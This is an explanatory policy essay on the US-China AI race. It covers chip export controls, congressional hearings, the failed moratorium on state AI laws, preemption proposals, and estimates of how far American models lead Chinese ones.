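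Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that federal investigators were examining whether someone had unlawfully rerouted chips. Documents also showed that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. By the end of November, Huang was back as chief executive, after Trump vouched for him.

Huang answered questions in a recorded interview on 1 December. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar called Huang "very naive" and said Huang had claimed not to know about Chinese efforts to steal American technology. He also said Huang no longer dismissed chip smuggling as "fake news" and had softened his opposition to a law against it. Moolenaar is a critic of Huang, who might describe the interview differently.

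In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026), Moolenaar said it was in the national interest for Nvidia and the country's "other AI champions" to succeed. But he thought American companies should never give Chinese companies their most advanced chips. He therefore treats Nvidia's success as part of the competition with China while supporting rules that would reduce the company's sales.

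Democrats have also criticised Trump over chips. When he met Xi in September 2026, Senators Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim held a press conference about it, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### The defence bill of December 2026

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members often try to add other measures to it. In 2025 they tried to include a requirement that chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia and the White House opposed the requirement, and negotiators left it out.

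In July 2026 members began trying to add three export-control measures to the next defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The measures were the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, which limits chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The Select Committee had asked for closer work with allies on such equipment. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

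The measures also needed the support of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Scott first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the sponsors needed, though both chambers still had to vote on the final bill.

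As Faisal describes it, the AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips, or anything comparable, to China for at least 18 months. Congress would be setting such a limit for the first time, instead of leaving it to the Commerce Department. But the government still lets Nvidia sell the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell, to China case by case. If that continues, Chinese companies could keep buying chips far better than the H20s that the Select Committee tried to deny them in April 2025.

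## How did the 2025 hearings turn the race into a case against state AI laws?

The House Select Committee mostly cited competition with China as a reason for new rules, especially on chips. In the spring of 2025, Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce, which had much more say over technology law, cited it to argue against rules. Republicans on both committees soon focused on the states, which had passed most of the country's AI laws.

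### Cruz's choice between America and Europe

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May. In the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation. The witnesses were Altman, Smith, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

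Cruz said the country had to choose between the light regulation of the early internet and Europe's "command and control policies", according to the transcript in Lima-Strong's *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025). He counted many measures as European-style, including Biden's executive order on AI, many state bills and even government guidance on best practices. He also announced a bill to create a regulatory "sandbox", which lets companies try out products while the government suspends some of its rules. He said the bill would also prevent "needless state overregulation".

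Cruz cited as a precedent a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes that he said Congress had passed in 1998. Congress originally set that moratorium for three years, then kept extending it and eventually made it permanent. It stopped states from taxing internet access and from singling out online commerce for extra taxes. States could still make rules about online fraud, privacy and safety, so the moratorium is a weak precedent for suspending their rules on AI.

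Cruz also wrongly said that his main example of a bad state bill, California's SB 1047, had been "overwhelmingly defeated". The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Cruz compared the bill to a vehicle licensing office for AI models. It would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but not state approval to release them.

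Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, linked China to state laws most directly. She said the American lead had shrunk to about six months and asked Altman what a patchwork of state rules would do to the country's competitiveness. Altman thought it would be "quite bad", and nobody on the panel disagreed. He found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules and said several bills before state legislatures would slow OpenAI down.

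But neither Lummis nor Altman named a state law that had delayed a model, or estimated how long such a law might delay one. Altman said it was very hard to know how far ahead the United States was, though he thought the lead was "not a huge amount of time".

### How Altman and Smith had changed

In 2023, Altman asked Congress for licences and safety tests. In 2025, when Cruz asked him how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, he said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, and his earlier proposal had covered only the more capable models. But he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" and didn't suggest a lighter form of licence.

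Altman accepted some regulation. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it was not, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that regulation should depend on risk. He also told John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process, though Hickenlooper had asked only about voluntary testing.

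Chinese progress does not seem to explain the change. Altman had already warned in 2023 that a licensing agency might let China move faster, and he wanted the agency anyway. In 2025, when Cruz asked about DeepSeek, he called it "not a huge deal". OpenAI's circumstances had changed more. ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users, and the company was building a very large data centre in Texas, so a delay would have harmed it much more than before, though Altman did not give this as his reason.

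Smith had moved in the same direction. In September 2023 he called licensing indispensable for some high-risk uses. He now warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", saying they would slow innovation. But at the end of the hearing he said the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews", so he may have objected more to 50 state approval systems than to a single federal one.

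### Would American standards help or hurt?

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, also wanted to win the race, but thought standards would help. She asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set standards for AI. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

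Cantwell compared such standards to the shared technical rules that let computers exchange web pages, and Intrator agreed that a common vocabulary would speed up the industry. But Cruz said that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. They were partly talking about different things, since a safety standard might restrict what a company may sell, while a format for exchanging data does not. Altman objected mostly to the timing. He feared that a bad standard could set the industry back, and wanted companies to work out the right ones before the government adopted them.

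Smith gave a better reason for American standards than Cantwell did. He thought the race would go to the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", and 78% of people live outside China and the United States. Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who had worked on the Senate roadmap, asked whether other countries would write their own standards if the United States had none. Smith said "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing" and gave privacy as an example. Congress had never passed a general privacy law, while Europe had passed two, and most large American companies now followed European rules at home because it was more efficient.

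This is close to Schumer's argument of 2023 and conflicts with simply removing rules. It also makes state laws look less important to the race. A state rule on employers' use of AI in hiring may slow adoption in that state, but it does little to stop a company in Kenya or Brazil from buying an American model. A rule that delays the model itself could matter everywhere, but few state laws in force in May 2025 were of that kind.

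### What the companies said they needed

None of the witnesses mentioned state AI laws when Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked each of them to say in five words or fewer what the government should do to help win the race. Smith wanted more electricians and broader AI education, and Intrator wanted large things to be easier to build. Su and Altman gave vaguer answers about innovation and supply chains.

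The executives spent much of the hearing asking for other things:

- **Power.** Altman expected the cost of AI to converge on the cost of energy, and could think of no more important long-term investment.
- **Permits.** Smith said Microsoft could usually get state and local permits for a data centre in six to nine months, but that a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24.
- **Data.** Altman warned that American developers could fall behind if other countries let their rivals train on more material.
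- **Exports.** All four were glad that Trump was rescinding a Biden rule that limited chip sales to many countries, though they accepted that some controls were necessary.

Smith's main complaint about permits was with Washington rather than the states. Intrator gave a more specific reason to worry about state AI laws. A company could build a very expensive data centre, and a new state law could then stop it from using the building fully. His worry is reasonable, although a law about what AI models may do would often apply wherever the computers were.

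Some of these requests had little to do with China. Schatz said that developers wanted to use other people's knowledge and creative work as data, and that they should pay for it. Paying would raise American companies' costs, so they can cite competition with China as a reason not to pay. But that competition doesn't settle who should bear those costs, and Smith accepted that creators should earn a living.

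Cruz ended by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for states or some other form of preemption. They mostly endorsed a single set of rules rather than a moratorium. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but liked the idea of one light federal approach. Su wanted an aligned federal approach with "really thoughtful regulation", and Intrator agreed with both. Smith was the most positive about giving the country time.

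### House Energy and Commerce

The House Energy and Commerce Committee had begun with energy, at a hearing on 9 April. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, described the contest as "the U.S. versus China" and said that the United States had the talent and the money but needed power and the right regulatory framework. *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), the record of the hearing, shows that both parties used the race against each other's policies. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat, said that Republicans seemed to be trying to lose the race, because they were raising tariffs on chips and steel and threatening support for clean energy and chip factories.

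Schmidt told the committee that AI more intelligent than humans could arrive within a decade, and that it was crucial for America to get there first. He asked for skilled immigration, a lot of energy and light regulation of cyber and biological threats. He complained that overlapping local, state and federal rules slowed things down. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data, asked for one federal standard to avoid a patchwork of state laws. David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, also saw AI as a race, but he wanted the government to require companies to test new models for dangers such as helping terrorists.

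The full committee had approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws before the subcommittee hearing on 21 May. News From The States reported that many Republicans who had supported federal AI rules in the previous Congress were now arguing for a moratorium.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the fullest case that state AI laws would hurt the US in its race with China. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), he said American developers faced rules from both Europe and states such as California, which would undercut the effort to stay ahead of China. State legislators had introduced about 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a new company might face hundreds of different definitions, duties and legal threats. Thierer noted that some Democratic governors were also worried. Jared Polis of Colorado, who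 had signed the first broad state AI law in 2024, now supported a federal moratorium.

Counting bills exaggerates the problem, because most state bills never become law. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, said about half of the proposals concerned deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). The Colorado law hadn't yet taken effect. The moratorium's supporters were therefore mainly predicting harm to the American lead, though companies may have been right to worry about what the states might do next.

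Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, gave figures for that lead. In 2024, American private investment in AI was 12 times China's, and the United States produced 40 leading models to China's 15. He wanted to show how much the country could lose through bad regulation. But the figures also show that the United States was well ahead while states were free to regulate AI.

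Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, thought the lead was smaller, since many Chinese models were 85% to 90% of the way to the best American ones. He better explained how state laws could reduce it, arguing that America was ahead because of start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but only large companies could afford lawyers to follow different rules in every state. He had found it very hard to compete with a bigger rival for that reason when running a digital-asset company he founded.

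If Bhargava is right, conflicting laws might slow American AI by keeping out start-ups that could rival OpenAI, even if OpenAI itself can cope. States can reduce this danger by exempting small companies. SB 1047, for instance, would not have applied to a start-up that couldn't spend $100 million on training a model. Still, 50 states are unlikely to choose the same exemptions. Bhargava did support federal requirements for developers to disclose how they train and test their models, though, as long as these were simple.

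### What the moratorium would have stopped

House Republicans published the moratorium on 11 May, three days after Cruz asked about a learning period. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered software whose scores, classifications or recommendations influence or replace human decisions. That would include much more than the chatbots and most advanced models that people usually have in mind when they talk about a race with China.

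The moratorium exempted laws that help companies deploy AI and general laws that treat AI like other technology. Before the House voted, Republicans also exempted laws with criminal penalties. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House's AI task force, was irritated by claims that the moratorium would end consumer protection. He told critics to "read the freaking bill" and said states could still use their laws against fraud and deceptive business practices.

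Obernolte was right about that, but many state AI laws add protections that general laws lack. At the 21 May hearing, Pallone listed laws that make companies disclose when they are using AI, and others that protect people when companies use it to deny them healthcare, housing or work. Someone who doesn't know that an algorithm rejected their application can hardly sue over it. Kak added that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and that some harms cannot be undone. Her example was Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot.

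The moratorium was part of a huge budget bill, alongside $500 million to modernise the Commerce Department's computer systems with AI. Obernolte argued that the two belonged together, because state laws might interfere with the federal government's use of the new systems. Using this kind of budget bill also had a procedural advantage, because the Senate can pass it with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May.

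### Should Congress act before it stops the states?

Members at the 21 May hearing disagreed less about the final goal than about what Congress should do first. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for companies and consumers. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, wanted Congress to pass national protections first and deal with preemption afterwards. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, accused Republicans of acting in the wrong order.

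Obernolte argued for stopping the states before Congress passed its own AI law. Congress had tried for years to pass a national privacy law, and he said the states were now the main opponents because they had written their own laws and did not want to lose them. He feared the same would happen with AI if Congress waited. He didn't want the moratorium to last ten years and hoped for a federal law within months.

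Trahan blamed the technology companies and Republican leaders for the failure of the privacy bill. She thought a moratorium would give Congress less reason to act, and over ten years this seems the more likely result. Companies that dislike state laws have a strong reason to accept a moderate federal one, but they would lose that reason if Congress had already suspended the state laws without replacing them. Obernolte's intentions would not have bound a later Congress, and the bill set no deadline for federal rules.

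Heather said that Europe would never let its member countries regulate AI separately. That is a good argument for national rules, and it does not depend on China. But the European Union prevented a patchwork by passing a law that binds companies in every member country, whereas the moratorium would have removed many of the binding American rules on AI without replacing them.

### How the Senate removed it

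The Senate's rules don't allow this kind of budget bill to include provisions that have little to do with the budget. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium in June as a condition on federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. After the Senate's rules adviser raised concerns, Cruz limited the condition to a new fund of $500 million. He could then describe the moratorium as voluntary, since a state could refuse the money. Cantwell argued that the wording still put the states' existing broadband grants at risk.

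Opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress against the House version in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in June that she hadn't known about the moratorium when she voted for the budget bill and would have voted against it if she had. The bill had passed by one vote, so hers could have defeated it. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the Senate version. Amodei called a ten-year moratorium too blunt, because AI was changing so quickly, and proposed a federal transparency rule for developers.

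Hawley also opposed the moratorium, although he had wanted to separate American AI from China as far as possible. He and most other Republican opponents objected that it took power from the states and protected large technology companies from laws about children or the use of people's voices and faces. They could make these objections without denying that China was a dangerous rival.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cared especially about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and people's likenesses, as long as those laws did not burden AI too heavily. The next day she abandoned the deal because she thought this condition made the exemptions too weak. She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

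The Senate passed that amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. The result overstates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost. But it shows that few senators were willing to defend the moratorium in public when the deal failed.

### From Cruz's bill to the executive order

The White House continued the effort in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, by telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money on AI. In September Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, the bill he had promised in May. It would have let companies apply for renewable two-year waivers from federal regulations for an AI product if they explained how they would manage its risks. Despite what Cruz had said at the hearing, the bill would not have overridden state laws.

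In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump supported the attempt and wrote that China would easily catch up if the United States had 50 different sets of rules. Members of both parties objected again, and Scalise gave up in early December.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some of their broadband money. The order also called for officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, with exceptions for some, including those on child safety.

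An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states could keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stopped them. The stakes had risen for both sides in September, when Newsom signed a California law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Unlike most of the state laws that Congress had debated in May, it applies directly to the companies at the front of the race, and it was one of the few binding safety rules they faced in the United States. At a House hearing in January 2026, Democrats criticised Kratsios over the administration's campaign, according to Lima-Strong's *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (2026).

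### Preemption with federal rules

In June 2026 Obernolte published a draft bill with Trahan, who had called the earlier moratorium a giveaway to the technology industry. The draft would preempt state laws for three years and put some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

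The draft was much narrower than the 2025 proposals. The details of its federal duties come from Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

| Proposal | State laws affected | Length | New federal duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI or automated decisions | 10 years | None |
| Cruz's Senate version, June 2025 | Similar laws, in states that took the new money | 10 years | None |
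| Blackburn and Cruz's deal, 29 June 2025 | The same, with exemptions for some laws on child safety and likenesses | 5 years | None |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws targeting the development of AI models | 3 years | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks |

The draft largely answers Trahan's earlier objection, since developers would have federal duties while the states waited. It also fits the argument about China better. If the worry is that state laws will delay the best American models, Congress can preempt laws about developing models and leave the states to regulate how landlords or insurers use them. The draft's main weakness is that states could not go further if the federal duties proved too light.

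By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws in exchange for giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

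## Would stricter American rules hand the lead to China?

In May 2026 President Trump planned to sign an executive order that invited AI developers to let the government test powerful new models 90 days before release. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Two weeks later he signed a version that shortened the 90 days to 30, as Sheehan (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*.

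Testing under the order is voluntary. But Senate negotiators have been drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, so Congress may soon have to decide how much it can delay American developers before they lose their lead. People who make the race argument think the answer is very little. They are right only if China is unwilling to stop, the rule would slow American developers, the gap between the two countries is small, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

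### Would China hold back?

Williams (2025) argues that stricter American rules would not hand the lead to China. Xi has called the struggle for leadership in AI and innovation the "front line and main battlefield" of international competition, and Williams thinks the stakes are too high for either country to relent. Events in 2026 fit this view. Both countries kept racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026).

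Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, called it "complete BS" that China would keep going and win if the United States slowed down, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Nobody has tested the claim, because the United States has never slowed down.

China's own laws offer some evidence. Beijing has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI since 2021, starting with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The most important, the 2023 regulation on generative AI, requires a company to register a model with the government before offering it to the Chinese public, and to test it with thousands of questions about sensitive subjects, from inciting subversion to age discrimination. According to Sheehan, the model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly", and the company must screen its training data in a similar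 way. Newer rules require labels on AI-generated content and address psychological harm to users and job losses.

So Beijing will accept delays to its own companies when it cares enough about the reason, which in 2023 was mainly censorship. The rules have done much less about the dangers that worry American safety advocates. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. The rules also apply when a company offers a model to the public, not when it trains one, so they are little evidence of whether China would stop training more powerful systems.

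The two governments have talked about AI, with modest results. Both signed the declaration of the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was easy to make because it didn't require either country to develop AI more slowly, but it shows that they can agree when both fear the same outcome. A joint slowdown would require much more of both countries, and each would need a way to verify it. It is therefore reasonable to assume that China won't stop if the United States acts alone, but no one has shown that China would also refuse to stop if the two countries acted together.

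### Did China's rules slow its developers?

China's rules did slow its AI companies at first. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for approval, while others looked at the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial uses. A member of Congress who fears that an American licence would delay developers by months can cite China as an example.

Yet Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones while facing what Sheehan considers the world's most burdensome AI rules. He thinks money, talent and computing power matter far more than policy, and does not believe the rules helped developers catch up. He also thinks Beijing regulated sensibly. It issued narrow rules quickly, left many details to technical standards that companies helped write, and learned from frequent meetings with developers. Approval became faster as regulators came to understand the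 technology.

This is good evidence that a country can regulate AI heavily and still make fast progress. It is weaker evidence that the rules did not hold China back, because nobody knows how well Chinese companies would have done without them, or what the companies that left the field would have built. Catching up is also easier than leading, since a follower can see which methods work. The same regulatory delay might do more damage to a company that has to find those methods itself.

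Chinese officials also seem to have worried that strict rules would hold back their AI industry. Their April 2023 draft rules would have required developers to verify that their training data was true and accurate. The final version required them only to take steps to improve the data, and it exempted research that a company does not offer to the public.

### Rules in California, New York and Europe

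The American laws on the most advanced models require much less than China's rules. California's law of September 2025 gives the largest developers 15 days to report a serious incident and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law of December 2025 allows 72 hours. Developers must pay staff and lawyers to comply, but neither law makes them wait for a permit, so any delay should be small compared with the months some Chinese companies spent waiting.

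The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, although they don't need approval before release either. Companies that use AI for purposes the law considers high-risk, such as hiring, have more duties. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that these duties would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

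These two estimates are hard to compare, and neither helps much in assessing the race against China. Both predate ChatGPT, and they measure the cost of using AI for particular purposes, not the time it takes to develop a leading model. They are more relevant to Bhargava's worry about start-ups.

European rules have delayed some products, but a delay in one market doesn't have to slow the technology itself. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but to people in the EU only in July, after questions from privacy regulators. The delay was a real loss for Europeans who wanted to use it, but Google already had the model and could keep improving it in the meantime, so the delay didn't help any Chinese developer build a better one.

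### Why is Europe behind?

Cruz warned in 2025 against European-style regulation, and Europe is far behind in AI. Stanford University counted three leading AI models from Europe in 2024 and 40 from the United States.

The EU's AI Act can't explain much of America's lead over Europe. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. By then, American companies had been well ahead for years. Regulation could still have contributed, because investors may have expected strict rules before the Act took effect, and Europe's privacy law has applied since 2018.

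Britain left the EU and never adopted the AI Act, yet American Affairs groups it with France as a middle power that once hoped to stay competitive. The magazine's explanation is that building the most advanced models takes so much talent, data, energy and computing power that only the United States and China can realistically supply it. Figures from Foreign Affairs support this. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, which leaves about a fifth for Europe and everyone else.

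In his 2024 report on EU competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed both regulation and a shortage of capital. He found that almost 30% of European start-ups that reached a $1 billion valuation between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. This gives some support to Dally's and Rounds's fear that developers will leave. But most of these companies did not make AI, and many left to be near American investors and customers. An American company that moved abroad to escape a testing rule would be moving away from them.

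Regulation may be part of Europe's problem, but the United States has the money and chips that Europe lacks, so it could probably adopt some European rules without ending up in Europe's position.

### How large is the gap?

The Select Committee's DeepSeek report quoted an executive who said that some people in the industry claimed an American lead of 18 months, but that the real lead was closer to three. Both figures fall outside the range that Epoch AI has measured. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

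The executive was much closer to the truth than the people who claimed 18 months. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. In Epoch AI's list of leading American models, that falls between OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 137 and came out four months before R1, and o1, which scored 143 and came out one month before. But the committee didn't publish its report until April 2025, three months after R1's release, and on the same day OpenAI released o3, which scored 147. The highest Chinese scores in Epoch's data up to December 2025 were still slightly lower, at about 145, though the margins of error overlap.

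In 2026 the estimates diverged. The government testers at CAISI assume that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty, and they estimate the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the test results. They then find when an American model first reached the same capability as the Chinese model. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 used a similar method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* to assess Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026.

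| Chinese model | Who measured it, and how | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | NIST, with tests chosen in advance | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek, with tests it chose itself | About 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, cyber tasks only | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
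| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, using Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. DeepSeek had an obvious reason to report tests on which its model did well. CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, because its job includes promoting American leadership in AI. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, which are harder to train for. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave more than half the weight in its index to agents and short coding tasks. Scaling01 thinks this index measures everyday usefulness better than general capability, and prefers Epoch's index because it accounts for each test's difficulty.

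Many people concluded that summer that China had caught up. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead American policymakers had relied on may be gone.

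News reports also gave the gap as a percentage. In April, Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, again the lowest on record. A gap of 6% can hardly be a record low if it was 2.7% two months earlier, so these analysts must be measuring different things. Converting any of these percentages into months would also require knowing how fast the scores rise.

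The gap looked much wider by December. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先* (roughly, "Why American AI models are ahead again"), reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth, down from fourth before Artificial Analysis added harder and less public tests in late October. Part of the change therefore comes from the new tests, which Qi thinks may have exposed a gap that the old ones missed.

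By the better measurements, the American lead was roughly four to eight months for most of this period. That is longer than the executive believed, but short enough for a long delay to matter.

### An argument from 2023

Before most of this evidence existed, Helen Toner and two fellow researchers argued that regulation would not cost America its lead. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, were answering Altman's warning to the Senate that a new agency might let China make faster progress. They gave several reasons to doubt it:

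- Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind.
- China depended on American research and chips. Of the Chinese models whose chips they could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and only three used Chinese ones.
- Chinese developers faced stricter rules than American ones. One chief executive joked that their models couldn't even count to ten, because eight and nine would recall the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

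The first reason, that China was two or three years behind, has not held up. Russell gave senators a similar picture that July, but China reached the American frontier of early 2023 much sooner than that, and DeepSeek's R1 came within months of the best American models. The paper's suggestion that the CCP's approach could be "a real impediment" to Chinese companies also now looks too pessimistic about China.

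Their argument that China depends on the leading AI developers has held up better. They compared China to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reported that Z.AI's next flagship model was late, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation. It also reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. Both claims come from unnamed sources, but they suggest that leading Chinese developers still rely on American models and chips.

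Sheehan reached much the same conclusion as Toner and her colleagues from almost the opposite facts. They thought the United States could regulate without handing China the lead because China was far behind and its own rules would hold it back, whereas he thinks so because China caught up despite its rules. The conclusion can follow from either set of facts, though it is fair to be suspicious of that. If strict rules slow developers a lot, they slow Chinese developers too, and if they don't, American rules would do little damage. A supporter of the race argument therefore has to show that a particular American rule would cause more delay than China's rules do. A rule that stops training could, as could a requirement to get a licence from an understaffed agency, but 30 days of testing seems much less likely to.

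### How long a delay would change who leads?

If, for example, the test period in Trump's two drafts were compulsory and delayed the release of every new American model by its full length, while Chinese developers carried on as before, the American lead would shrink by the length of the delay. China would go ahead only if the delay were longer than the lead.

| Lead before the rule | Lead after a 30-day delay | Lead after a 90-day delay |
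|---|---|---|
| 8 months (V4 Pro, government tests) | 7 months | 5 months |
| 5 months (Kimi K3, Epoch's index) | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 months (the executive) | 2 months | None |
| 1.5 months (Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis) | Half a month | China leads by 1.5 months |

On these numbers, 30 days would never change who leads. Trump's worry about 90 days makes sense only if the lead was three months or less. That same month, the government's testers had estimated the lead at about eight months.

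The calculation holds only if a company can train its next model while officials test the last one, so that the country loses the time only once. If each test also delayed work on the next model, the losses would accumulate. A company that planned a major release every six months and lost one month each time would fall behind by nearly two months a year, and a five-month lead would be gone in about three years. This is a good reason to write a rule that delays release but not training.

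Other assumptions probably overstate the harm the rule would do. Companies already test their models before release, and the government could run its tests at the same time. Chinese developers who learn from American models would also have to wait longer for each new one. A delay in selling a model doesn't stop the government from using it, so the lead that matters for national security might not shrink at all.

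A pause in training is different, because American models would stop improving while Chinese models continued to advance. The lead would then depend on how long China needs to match the best American model, which can be longer than the time since American models were at China's present level. Scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected users in April 2026, about nine to 11 months after its release. If every American laboratory had paused for six months on its release date, the United States would have kept a lead of about three to five months, while a one-year pause would probably have ended the lead. The projection assumes that Chinese progress continues at its recent pace, but it might slow without new American models to learn from.

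### Would a Chinese lead be worse than the harms the rules prevent?

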